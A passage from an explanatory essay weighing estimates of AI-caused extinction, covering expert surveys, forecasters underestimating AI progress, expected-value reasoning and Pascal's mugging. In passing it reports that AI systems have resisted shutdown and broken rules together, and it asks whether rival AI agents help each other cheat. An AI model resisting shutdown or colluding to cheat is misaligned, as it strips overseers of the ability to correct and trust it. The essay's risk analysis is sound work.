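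Because of these problems, we can't tell from the surveys whether the risk is 1% or 10%. But most of the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave extinction or something similar at least a 5% chance, and many of them were optimists overall, so worry about extreme outcomes isn't limited to a few people at AI companies.

### What it means that forecasters underestimated AI

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts and other specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. Researchers have also kept moving their dates for machines that can do every task earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one.

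This is a good reason to put less weight on the superforecasters' 0.38%, particularly if they reached it by assuming that powerful AI was a long way off. The Forecasting Institute's 2026 results suggest how much that assumption could matter, since its experts' estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was five times higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress.

But forecasters can be wrong about the speed of AI and still be right about the danger. A machine that wins a mathematics medal ten years earlier than expected could still be obedient. Faster progress mostly raises the chance that very capable systems arrive before humans are ready for them, which is part of the first step. It is much weaker evidence about whether those systems would attack anyone, or whether there would be survivors.

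Researchers don't always treat the timing of advanced AI and the risk of extinction as closely linked. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, they moved their date for machines that can do every task about 12 years closer, but their median answer to the general extinction question stayed at 5% and the mean rose by only half a percentage point.

### Small chances and very large stakes

A risk as small as Ben's figure of 0.5% can still be worth worrying about if the possible loss is large enough. People insure their houses against fires that will almost certainly never happen, because losing a house would be so bad. The world has about 8.3 billion people, so a 0.5% chance that all of them die is equivalent, on average, to about 41 million deaths. A safety measure that removed a tenth of that risk would save about 4 million lives on average. Some philosophers would also count all the people who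 might live in future centuries, which makes the total far larger.

The problem with this argument is that anyone with a frightening enough story could use it, and a robot war is a very compelling story. Philosophers call an extreme version "Pascal's mugging". A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a trillion lives if you hand it over. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if you give him even a one in a billion chance of telling the truth, the expected number of lives saved is a thousand. If you hesitate, he can promise to save more.

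A probability invented to go with a story shouldn't be given this much weight. The argument is much stronger when there is evidence for the probability, when it isn't absurdly small, and when a particular action would lower it. Tracking asteroids meets all three conditions, while AI safety meets them less clearly. Experts' estimates are mostly far above one in a billion, and researchers have seen AI systems resist shutdown and break rules together. But it is harder to say how much any safety measure would reduce the risk, and some could do harm. For example, slowing AI down might delay a cure for a disease, and the calculation should include the deaths caused by that delay.

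Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a related objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some evidence could prove them wrong, or they become like religious ones. This is a fair objection to anyone who gives a probability of extinction without explaining how extinction would happen. It is weaker against an estimate broken into steps, because people can test parts of it now. For example, they can check how many workers the chip industry still needs, or whether AI agents from rival companies help each other cheat.

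People who agree on the probability may still disagree about what to do. In the December 2024 survey, half the researchers put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. When AI Impacts asked which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a slower pace and another 34% chose a faster one.
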